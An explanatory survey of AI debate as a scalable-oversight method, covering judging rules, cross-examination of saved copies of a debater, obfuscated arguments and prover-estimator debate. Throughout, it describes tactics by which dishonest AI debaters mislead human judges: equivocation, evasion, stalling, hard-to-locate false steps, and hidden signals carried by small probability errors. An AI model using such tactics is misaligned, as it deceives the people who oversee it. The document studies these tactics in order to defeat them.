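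Liu and colleagues divided their debates about detective stories into three stages, with one speech per side in each: an account of the scene, the arguments and the rebuttals. In a rebuttal, the debater could reinterpret the evidence but couldn't add to it. This stops a debater from ending on a new clue that the other side can't examine. But it would also have stopped Bob from answering the passport objection in the vacation debate, because his reply that expedited service takes two weeks is new evidence, even though the judge needs it. Under this rule, an honest debater has to foresee objections and use some of its earlier speech to prepare for them.

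The rule about one line of reasoning was more specific than a general instruction to be consistent. Carro and colleagues gave each debater a broad position and a specific claim, and the debater had to argue for the claim in a way that fitted the position. In a debate about supersonic aviation, for example, the false broad position was that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and the false specific claim was that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The rule addressed the worry that two AI debaters, because developers train them to be truthful, might make the same point in different words.

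In that study, the broad true position supported the specific true claim, so the honest debater could follow the rule easily. Real questions often lack that support, and an honest debater may need to admit that the opponent is right in general but wrong about this case. A judge who expects each debater to argue for a single position throughout could mistake that admission for a contradiction.

### Limits on length and on what counts as the answer

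Carro and colleagues asked for at most 100 words per turn to keep human judges attentive. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on criticisms and rebuttals, but not on the solution being debated, and penalised debaters more the further they went over. In early runs without limits, the critic's texts became much longer and the critic won nearly every debate, because the AI judge favoured long texts.

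The paper acknowledges that the limits also prevent Bob from explaining subtle errors in enough detail. In a dispute about meaning, they burden the honest debater more. A dishonest debater can write "the iceberg's displacement" in three words, but an honest debater may need several sentences to separate the possible meanings and say which one the argument requires.

All three judge prompts in Kenton and colleagues' appendix say that the decision depends "*solely*" on whether Alice's original solution is correct. In protocol A, the judge reads only that solution. In AB, Bob criticises it, and in ABA, Alice then writes a rebuttal. Alice gets a second turn only in ABA, so that is the only protocol in which the instruction can stop her from replacing her answer after seeing the criticism.

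The ABA prompt also tells the judge to ignore who spoke last and to be critical of both debaters, because Bob looks for flaws even in correct solutions and Alice defends her solution even when it's wrong. This is almost the opposite of the OpenAI instruction to assume that one debater is honest.

Holding Alice to her original answer is easy when that answer is a number, but if it is in ordinary language, she could change what it means without changing the wording. The rule can also give the judge more work, because Alice's final answer could be right even if Bob finds a real mistake in her reasoning. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to solve the problem themselves, which is much harder than checking the mistake. In the recursive format, by contrast, a single disputed step can decide the debate.

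### A written record of unanswered points

Competitive debaters take notes to track which arguments have had a reply, and they call an argument "dropped" if the other side never answers it. The prompt for AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses this approach. The judge must identify the main points of disagreement, check whether each rebuttal directly addresses the opponent's claim, and list the dropped arguments.

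The judge must also assess each dropped argument as if it had not been dropped, then decide whether the silence significantly weakens the side that dropped it. A weak argument therefore doesn't become decisive just because nobody answered it. Otherwise, an opponent could make ten poor objections and win on the ones an honest debater had no room to answer. The prompt also warns the judge not to credit the same argument twice.

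Software can keep such notes too. The debating program in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) maintains a "debate flow tree", which imitates human note-taking. The tree records each claim with its supporting arguments and labels the claim as proposed or under attack. Each attack appears as a new branch below the claim. The program updates the tree after each speech and uses it to choose what its own side should say next.

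The same tree could help a judge quickly see when a debater switches topics. In the vacation debate, the passport objection would be a branch under "Bali". If Bob talked about beaches instead of answering the objection, his point would appear as a new claim elsewhere in the tree, and the objection would still have no reply under it.

Bob's smoother reply, that people fly to Bali at short notice all the time, is harder to record because a person or program has to decide whether it belongs under the objection as an answer. If it is placed there, the evasion looks like a reply. A change of meaning might not show in the tree, because the entry would contain the same words before and after.

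Barnes and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both gave human judges part of such a record. The OpenAI format listed each side's arguments and objections in separate columns, and its rule about conceding or challenging objections kept debaters from silently dropping one before the last round. But it didn't show judges every open question in a free exchange. In Michael and colleagues' interface, a panel beside the transcript collected all the quotations in the order they appeared in the story. This helped judges see how the evidence fitted together in long debates, but it didn't show which arguments had been answered.

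Liu and colleagues made participants wait a minimum time on each speech and mark it as read before continuing. This prevents skipping but leaves all the tracking to the reader. They also adapted a scoring rubric from Public Forum, a competitive debate format, for an AI judge that screened the debates before the human study. For human judges, they propose checklists covering evidence, logic and responses to counterarguments. They cite research on courtroom judges in support and say the idea needs further evaluation in AI debate.

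Researchers could run a fairly simple test in which two groups judge the same debates, one with a list of open objections and one without. They could then compare how accurate each group's verdicts were and how often each group detected evasive or shifting arguments. A third group should get a list containing errors, because an AI system that maintained the list could use it to mislead the judge.

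### Why a narrower dispute can favour the equivocator

Recursion gives the judge less to read by removing context, but whether a claim is ambiguous often depends on its context. Barnes and colleagues found that every stricter format they considered, including formal styles of argument and commitments made in advance, still let dishonest debaters reinterpret their own claims. They also expected a small piece of an argument to become more ambiguous when separated from the rest.

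In the sample debate about primes, the judge must decide in the last round whether there are two primes between 5 and 10. The claim is true if the range includes 5. If the honest debater hadn't obtained a definition beforehand, a judge who followed the rules and looked only at this round could reasonably decide for the dishonest debater. That would settle the whole debate in favour of nine primes. The mistake would be in the previous round, where the dishonest debater counted 5 in both ranges.

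If the honest debater spends some of its 250 characters explaining how the phrase was used earlier, the judge again has to do the kind of tracking that recursion was supposed to make unnecessary. The dishonest debater could also choose which challenged objection to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards the phrase whose meaning was hardest to establish.

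## Cross-examining separate copies of a debater

In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater decides whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 only after seeing which half the honest debater attacks. Cross-examination removes this advantage by letting the honest debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to answer without knowing which meaning will help it later.

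Cross-examining separate copies requires AI debaters. Barnes told Filan that being able to save a debater and question it later made debate feel a lot more promising, and that nobody can do the same with a person. A language model responds to the text it receives as input, so deleting the later messages restores the earlier debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which defines cross-examination formally, points out that deleting messages is more efficient than running several copies at once.

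### How the questioning works

The procedure that Barnes and colleagues describe has four steps.

1. A debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier, such as a claim or an objection, and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy knows nothing of what happened later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. The debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times, and the copies can't communicate with each other.
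4. The debater chooses which answer to show the judge. The question and answer then take the place of an argument in that round.

Suppose the copy comes from just after the dishonest debater claimed that there are two primes between 5 and 10. It knows the whole argument, including the claim that there are three primes between 0 and 5, but it doesn't know which part the honest debater will attack. The honest debater waits for the copy's answer and then attacks whichever part that answer makes false, so the copy would gain nothing by trying to predict the attack.

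Most of the questioning takes none of the judge's time, because the judge reads only what the questioner shows. But one question and answer can take up 400 characters, compared with 250 for a whole argument, and two conflicting answers to one question can take up 600.

The same method could stop a debater from pretending not to understand. In the comments on the writeup, the team proposed that a question should mean whatever a copy of the questioner, saved when it wrote the question, would say it meant. In the 2019 exchange about uneven ice, the dishonest debater would have had no excuse to stall by asking what "the density varying" meant, because a copy could have told it. The team was less sure how to settle the meaning of the debate's opening question, because a human asks it.

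*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a stricter version. At any point, a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer carries over into the main debate. This makes it harder to give vague replies, but honest debaters sometimes need to answer something other than "true" or "false", for example when a question contains a false assumption.

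### The dilemma for a dishonest debater

An equivocal argument relies on a claim that is true in one sense but supports the conclusion only in another. The honest debater can ask ten separate copies of its opponent which sense they mean. If they all choose the sense that makes the claim true, the honest debater attacks the step from the claim to the conclusion. If they all choose the sense that supports the conclusion, it attacks the claim. If the copies disagree, it shows the judge two conflicting answers.

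This also helps with phrases that leave many details open, because the honest debater can ask about all of them without the judge seeing, then show the judge only the answer that matters. Barnes and colleagues argue that a dishonest debater would in effect have to construct its whole argument at the start and keep to it. They call this reasoning "hand-wavy" and think some dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably through a mix of evasion and inconsistency.

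Asking separate copies of a debater the same question makes inconsistency hard to hide. If each copy has at least a 50% chance of giving the answer that hurts its side, the chance that at least one of ten copies gives it is over 99.9%.

Repetition also works against an honest debater that makes mistakes. If an honest model misreads a question 5% of the time, ten copies will produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time. The rules let the opponent show the judge that answer and leave out the other nine. A judge who knew that nine copies had agreed would probably treat the tenth answer as a slip, so it would help to show the judge how many times the opponent asked.

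### The melting iceberg

Barnes and colleagues discuss an example from their physics debates, about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

If the ice weighs 900 grams, it has to push aside 900 millilitres of water to float, since the air adds almost nothing to the weight. At first, 700 millilitres of ice and 200 millilitres of the bubble are below the waterline. Once water has replaced the air, the ice sinks until 900 millilitres of it are under water, so the water level stays the same.

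| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | Afterwards | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 700 ml | 900 ml | True | Doesn't follow |
| Ice and air | 900 ml | 900 ml | False | Would follow |

The honest debater asks copies of its opponent whether the phrase covers the ice and the air or only the ice.

If the copies usually say only the ice, the displacement does increase, and the honest debater attacks the conclusion. The water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the argument no longer includes that claim. The judge must recognise that the submerged part of the bubble was already pushing water aside. A judge who doesn't know enough physics to see this could dismiss the attack as a quibble.

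If the copies usually say ice and air, Barnes and colleagues would have the honest debater attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The judge has to see that "the iceberg" now includes something that has left the water. This is probably easier, because the judge doesn't need to know how floating works.

The copies might also refuse to answer or say that neither option is correct. Barnes and colleagues hope the honest debater could then rephrase the question to meet the complaint and, if that fails, quote the replies to show that its opponent is being evasive. The judge must then tell evasion from a fair correction. "Neither" could be an honest answer, since "displacement" might also refer to the air that the iceberg pushes aside. An honest debater would then say what it did mean, and its opponent could attack that meaning. A debater that rejects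 every version of the question and never offers its own meaning gives the judge better evidence of evasion than a single "neither" does.

A dishonest debater could also define the phrase to mean only the ice and later argue as if it included the air. The honest debater would show the judge the earlier answer next to the later argument. The judge would still have to notice that the two conflict and that the conclusion depends on the difference, but could do so by comparing two short texts instead of remembering how the debater used the phrase throughout.

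Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win reliably if the copies give either definition. They also say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They give no figures for how often it changed a verdict or helped a judge notice a change of meaning.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory in which ordinary debate can answer any question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. A question is in NEXP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in exponential time, so the evidence can be exponentially long.

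For example, imagine 2¹⁰⁰ classes and a short rule that determines which pairs clash. Can all the classes fit into three time slots without a clash? Nobody could write out the full timetable, let alone show it to a judge.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a timetable exists. If Bob asks her when two clashing classes take place, she can put one in slot 1 and the other in slot 2. She can invent the timetable as she goes, choosing each answer to fit her earlier ones.

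Bob does better with two copies of Alice that can't communicate. Each has to name a slot without knowing which other class Bob asked about, so the copies can reliably avoid a clash only by following the same fixed timetable. Every possible timetable contains a clash, so Bob asks about two classes that clash in theirs. If the copies answer at random instead, Bob can ask several of them about the same class and show that their answers differ. The judge checks whether two short answers conflict.

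The same effect appears in multi-prover interactive proofs, where a judge with limited computing power questions provers that have unlimited computing power and may lie. By the early 1990s, computer scientists had proved that a judge who questions one prover can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and a judge who questions several provers that can't communicate can decide exactly those in NEXP. In debate, Bob finds the error for the judge, but these proofs have no opponent to do this. The judge chooses questions at random, so the provers have to encode their evidence in a form where any error affects many places.

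Barnes and colleagues explain why ordinary debate is limited to problems in PSPACE. Both sides see every move, so a computer can find the best play by searching through the possible transcripts, with only enough memory for one transcript at a time. This search fails when players have hidden information, because a player has to act the same way in all situations it can't tell apart. Questioning separate copies turns debate into a game between teams whose members don't all know the same things. Such team games are in NEXP if the number of moves is bounded (Demaine and Heroor, *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lecture notes, 2014).

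For debate itself, Barnes and colleagues sketch an argument using the computation with 2ⁿ steps. The dishonest debater describes each intermediate state only vaguely. They assume it has a value in mind for every bit of every state, so a copy of it from the start of the debate would give that value more than half the time. The honest debater can then treat these values as if its opponent had written them down, and attack whichever half of the computation contains a mistake.

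This continues until the debaters disagree about one step. If the dishonest debater keeps to its original values, the step is wrong and the judge can check it. If it changes the value of a bit to make the step correct, the honest debater asks copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for the same bit and very likely gets an answer that contradicts the change.

The honest debater has to know in advance how its opponent's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that it does, because both debaters are copies of the same model and so know the same things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if they raced a copy of themselves, each solving a different puzzle, they would concentrate on their own and learn little about the other. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters could share the model's internal calculations as well as its trained parameters, but admitted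 that such details were uncertain.

The sketch also requires a debater that can find a mistake in an exponentially long computation. No real system can do that, so obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the error, remain possible.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses more realistic debaters. The honest side needs only polynomial time, and the result covers problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time with access to human judgements. Cross-examination still makes the judge's work much lighter, because the judge's time grows with the length of a single question to a person instead of the amount of memory the computation uses. For a computation with a million steps, 100,000 bits of memory and questions of 100 bits, it cuts the judge's work from about two million operations to about 2,000, ignoring constant factors. With or without cross-examination,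 the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

The paper also considers questions on which people disagree. In its example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning but leaves out one study, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find that study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

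The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review. But even if a small shift in human judgement changes the final answer by no more than the size of that shift, the protocol requires about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. Because the theory relies on so many samples, it provides little evidence about whether one person reading one debate would recognise the flaw.

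Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call their method of checking one disputed step "cross-examination", but it doesn't use separate copies of a debater and reaches only PSPACE/poly, a close relative of PSPACE.

### Substitutes for copies in human debates

The OpenAI team used people as debaters, so it needed rules that would have a similar effect without copying anyone. It proposed two versions.

In good-faith backtracking, a debater objects when the opponent answers a question differently from what the debater expected. The debate returns to the round that the question was about. The opponent confirms which answer they will stick to, and the two replay the debate from there, so the objector can choose different arguments. If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as if each had committed to those answers at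 the start.

Either debater could ruin the debate by backtracking whenever they were losing, so the rule depends on good faith. Barnes and colleagues think that is acceptable in a trial meant to imitate AI debaters. But the rule also removes inconsistent answers before the judge can see them. A trial with backtracking could measure how well judges decide when debaters stick to their meanings, but not how often judges notice that a meaning has changed.

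The other version uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners, A and B, debate and write notes that the judge can't see. If A suspects that B has adapted an answer to suit the debate, A can challenge it. B's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. A's partner reads the whole debate so far and both answers, and guesses which one came from B's partner. A's team wins the debate if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version.

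A commenter noticed that A's partner could guess correctly half the time even if B had been honest. If judges were right in 90% of debates, a dishonest team could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 50% by making a groundless challenge. Making the team lose after a wrong guess wouldn't prevent this, because a 50% chance of winning would still be better than 10%.

Another commenter agreed that this was a "fatal flaw" and suggested that A ask B and B's partner a yes-or-no question and win if their answers differed. A groundless challenge would then rarely work against an honest team, but A could ask something so obscure that honest partners might disagree. If each partner were equally likely to say yes or no, they would disagree half the time, and the dishonest team would again have an even chance of winning.

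Obscure questions could trap honest AI debaters too, since copies of the same model might give different answers to a question that neither side's case depends on. The judge would have to recognise that the difference didn't matter.

A dishonest pair could also protect itself by always answering yes. One suggestion was to ask one partner whether a claim is true and the other whether it's false, choosing at random who gets which question. Another was to ask questions to which "yes" would damage the pair's case. Yes-or-no questions also make it harder to catch someone who has no fixed meaning in mind. In the word-guessing game, both partners could say yes when asked whether their notes contain a word, even if the notes don't contain it. Asking each partner for the word would expose this, but then someone has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, since one partner might say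 "dog" and the other "canine".

B's partner might also predict how the debate will go and give the answer that B now finds convenient. The two answers would match, so A's partner would have no inconsistency to detect.

### How dishonest debaters might still escape

Barnes and colleagues think the cross-examination game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Partners lose if they choose different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If they always play rock, the other team can predict it and play paper. If they each choose at random, they match only a third of the time.

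A dishonest debater has the same problem. Its copies need to agree on the hidden details of an argument, but its opponent, a copy of the same model, can predict whatever they would agree on. This favours the honest side in any one debate. In training, though, each side might keep changing its strategy in response to the other, and Barnes and colleagues worry that this could lead to strange or unstable behaviour. An honest debater doesn't need to hide its meaning, so this behaviour is probably worst while the models are still often dishonest.

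They also suspect that cross-examination gives dishonest debaters new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ends in a draw. They respond by looking for such strategies and changing the rules when they find one. This response is weaker than the general argument against inconsistency, because the team can only ban strategies it has thought of.

Non-committal answers are harder to rule out. A copy might say nothing definite enough for the honest debater to attack. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater needs definite claims to make a case, and that its opponent can show the judge an earlier refusal to confirm one. This works well if the debater repeats the claim in the same words, but if the debater rewords it, the judge has to recognise it as the claim it earlier refused to confirm, even though that refusal may have seemed merely careful.

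Cross-examination also leaves an honest debater some choice in what to say and how to say it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in the protocol for questions on which human judgements vary. At each step, Alice states a probability and Bob can object if she is too far off. Alice can make each probability slightly too high or too low without Bob being able to win an objection, and the direction of these errors can carry information unrelated to the question.

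Each error conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice still wins, and the verdict is still correct. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check for errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces how much the errors can convey but gives the judge more work. Their mathematical result shows that consistency checks and correct verdicts don't control everything a debater communicates. It measures what the messages reveal, whether or not the judge notices, so it doesn't show that they change anyone's mind.

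### Questioning a single debater

In consultancy, the judge questions one AI system, the consultant, which usually remembers the whole conversation. It can shift its position while keeping each new answer consistent with the earlier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that the consultant's answers can influence what the judge asks next, which the paper's theoretical model has to allow for. The consultant can therefore lead the questioning away from a weak point without refusing to answer anything.

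The judge also has to think of the right question. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges tried to draw out the correct answer from a consultant over three rounds. When an argument equivocates between two meanings, a judge may not know that both exist, but a debater that knows the subject can choose the question that separates them.

A debate between two debaters doesn't necessarily include this kind of cross-examination. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges could question either debater in each of three rounds and point out problems. But they were questioning the participants themselves, who had read everything so far and could adapt.

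The formal definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lets the judge, as well as the debaters, question separate copies of a debater. A judge could get part of the benefit by asking one model the same question in several new conversations, without showing it the earlier answers. This would expose inconsistent answers, but if the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the judge would have no opponent to explain what was wrong with it.

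*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. It gives methods for checking a single model, but they apply only under certain mathematical conditions. In one case, the result of the computation must stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements it uses are wrong. An argument that depends on one ambiguous phrase can fail this condition, because a single misjudgement of it could reverse the conclusion.

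### Tests with language models

Researchers have tried questioning language models to expose inconsistencies, though without the full debate procedure. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questions another over several turns about a claim the second model has made. The method treats inconsistent answers as a sign that the claim is false. The paper reports that this substantially improved the detection of factual errors.

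*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a more structured method for testing whether a model's explanation of an answer is consistent with its other answers. A program breaks a multiple-choice question, the model's answer and its explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. From these it writes yes-or-no questions, along with the answers the model should give if it is consistent, and then compares the model's actual answers with those. For example, if a model explained that the water level stays the same because the air trapped in the iceberg weighs almost nothing, one question might be whether the air adds much to the iceberg's weight, and the consistent answer would be "no".

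These methods make it more plausible that follow-up questions can reveal mistakes a model doesn't report. But they look for inconsistency, so they can miss an error that the model repeats consistently. In a debate, the opponent can attack a false claim once the copies agree on it. Neither method has an opposing debater, and in *Cross-Examiner* a program compares the answers, so the results don't show whether a person would notice a contradiction or understand why it matters.

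Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of human judges with and without cross-examination of separate copies. The best evidence on human judges is the OpenAI team's report that this kind of cross-examination seemed to help. Language models can now act as the debaters, so researchers could run the real procedure by removing messages from a model's context, without backtracking or teams of two.

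An experiment to test cross-examination would need three versions of the same debates: one without extra questions, one where the debater answers with the whole debate in view, and one where a copy from earlier in the debate answers. Without the second version, any improvement might come from asking more questions rather than from questioning the earlier copy. Judges would also report any change of meaning they noticed, so the experiment could show whether cross-examination helps them detect such changes as well as choose the right answer.

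## Long arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to what its claims mean. But a debater can commit to every detail from the start and still win if its argument contains a mistake that nobody can find. An obfuscated argument is a long argument of this kind, where the conclusion is false but neither debater knows which step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and whoever wrote it probably can't either.

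A debater making a long argument whose flaw neither side can find doesn't need to be evasive, shift meanings or contradict themselves. Watching for these tactics therefore doesn't help the judge, who may still vote for the wrong answer.

### How the problem appeared in 2020

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem after tightening the rules to prevent the evasions seen in the 2019 free-text debates. As before, people played both debaters and judges, and the questions were about physics. The team only accepted judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Such judges could follow an argument without already knowing the answer.

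Under the new rules, debaters also lost a small part of their score for choosing the next branch, so they couldn't stall by returning to the same question forever. Dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Irving and others had foreseen that such arguments were possible in theory. The new finding was that people could construct them in ordinary language and, as far as the team could tell, for every physics question it was studying. In an example about a ball attached to a pole, a reader of the post noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

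The debates show that people can build these arguments, but the post reports no error rates for the judges, so it's unclear how often one would fool them. The team also hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so a better physicist might have found some of the flaws.

The post's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor smaller than X and none larger than X, picking X so that the two reasons seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one is false, but if it could reliably say which, it could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice.

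The rules let the honest debater state this position precisely, by saying that the first reason has a 50% chance of being true and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. This accurately describes what the debater knows, but no one can use it to decide which branch to examine.

A debater can build such an argument for any false conclusion F by picking a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then arguing for both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, either A itself or, if A is true, the second claim. The debater then defends each of the two in the same way with a new uncertain claim, which gives four steps, then eight, and so on, with one false step each time. In a real debate, A also has to sound like something an honest debater would say.

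### The chance of reaching the error

Suppose every claim in a dishonest argument rests on four subclaims, and the debate narrows to one subclaim five times before the judge decides. The full argument then has 4⁵, or 1,024, final steps. If one of them is false and the honest debater can only guess which subclaim to challenge, it has to guess right five times in a row to reach it. The chance of that is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

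| False steps among the 1,024 | Chance that one debate reaches a false step | Debates needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 710 |
| 10 | 1% | 71 |
| 100 | 10% | 7 |

If a long argument has one false step that neither debater can find, the judge sees a true step in 1,023 debates out of 1,024. A judge who never makes a mistake would correctly accept that step and the dishonest debater would win, so better judges can't solve the problem.

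Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is only reliable for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either small or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. A team that could check every step wouldn't need an elaborate debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for mistakes.

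### Why questioning and suspicion don't help

Cross-examination catches a debater whose copies disagree. But in the RSA-2048 example, ten copies of the dishonest debater would all say that the number has no factor below X and mean the same thing by it. The claim is then definite, but the honest debater still doesn't know whether to attack it. Asking the copies where the mistake is wouldn't help, since they don't know either. Barnes and Christiano say they have no fix for the problem.

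Honest arguments are often long too, so telling judges to distrust long arguments would also count against honest debaters. An expert may know an answer through concepts and instincts from years of practice, but has to replace these with many small steps that a layperson can check. The team had written less than half of one honest argument when it reached around 30 claims.

A dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere without being able to say where. If the debater gives each of 30 independent steps a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. To reject this, the judge has to recognise that a step is almost certain, not just 96% likely. Disagreements over steps in the honest argument were about that small, and Barnes and Christiano say the judge would often need to be at least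 99% confident, which they consider probably unreasonable.

The honest debater might do better by arguing that someone could find a flaw in its argument if there were one. This could work for RSA-2048, because checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. In physics, the debater may have only a feeling, from solving many problems, that its opponent's approach will get messy. In the comments, the team doubted that a debater could justify such a feeling to a judge.

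### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest debater does about as much work as it would take to solve the problem directly, but has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A programmer, for instance, would have to document every piece of code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism.

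*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps debate recursive but changes who has to point out an error.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claim under debate is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
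4. After the last split, a person judges the chosen subclaim. If Alice said that Bob's probability was too high or too low, she gains or loses points according to how far off it was and whether she had the direction right.

Alice also earns points in earlier rounds for predicting how Bob's new probabilities will conflict with his old ones. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

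Suppose Alice's argument has four subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true and says that all four can't be true together. Alice has to pick one subclaim and say whether 75% is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.25 when the judge finds the subclaim true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 when it's false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" would also average out to zero.

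Now suppose that all four subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and Bob gives the same probabilities to deny her conclusion. Alice can pick any subclaim, say that 75% is too low, and gain 0.25 every time. The two cases could look the same to a judge reading the arguments, but the scores distinguish them without Bob having to find the flaw.

### What the guarantee assumes

The difference between these scores shrinks as the argument gets longer. If the conclusion requires all 1,000 steps to be true, Bob can deny it while giving each step a 99.9% chance, and even a perfectly honest Alice gains only 0.001 by correcting him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, one in which small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion.

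The number ρ measures how sensitive the main claim is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the main claim's probability is off by at most ρ × ε. When all q subclaims have to be true, ρ equals q. When the main claim is that most studies of a drug found it works, and two-thirds of them did, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

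Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her honest argument. Under these conditions, honesty guarantees her a minimum average reward. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy, needing little more computation than hers, that caps her average reward at a level that depends on how often her answers are right. When Alice plays her best strategy and Bob plays his best response to it, she should answer almost all questions correctly.

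The guarantee covers an average over many questions, so the judge can still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. It also requires Bob to have roughly the same knowledge as Alice. Irving accepted in the comments on the announcement that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The theorem proves only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computation grows as 8 to the power of the number of subclaims per round, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which a new definition of stability has since fixed.

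If the only arguments for a true answer are fragile, Bob can defeat them and the protocol rejects the true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. In reply to the announcement, Barnes wrote that the protocol therefore doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She argued that judges could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was accepting the honest ones. She also conceded that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and might have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

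### What the human still judges

In the corrected paper, the person judges only the last subclaim, and a fixed procedure compares Bob's probabilities between rounds. In the simpler version by Brown-Cohen and Irving, the judge also checks in each round whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier one. Neither version requires a person to track unanswered questions.

The judge's errors still matter. A commenter pointed out that Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, and asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving agreed that systematic bias could break the method and called it a big issue.

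Several pieces of evidence make an argument stable only if they don't all fail together, as three newspaper reports based on the same press release would. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

### Work from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that lets Bob object directly that Alice's argument is fragile. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that small errors would overturn the conclusion, in which case Alice loses, or choose a subclaim to debate next. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to each question separately.

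For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counted are incorrect or don't support the claim, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by picking one at random. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper could reverse the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, but he can object that her argument is too fragile.

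This gives a better rule than distrusting long arguments, because it penalises fragility regardless of length. But a 25% chance per round again comes to 1 in 1,024 over five rounds, so the protocol still has to run thousands of times to catch Alice reliably. By comparison, with 99 subclaims per round and a single false step at the end, blind guessing would succeed about once in 9.5 billion debates.

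Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it uses people's answers without assuming anything about how they reach them. Long arguments in which every step must hold remain too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that software can check for mathematics, and keeping debate for less exact claims.

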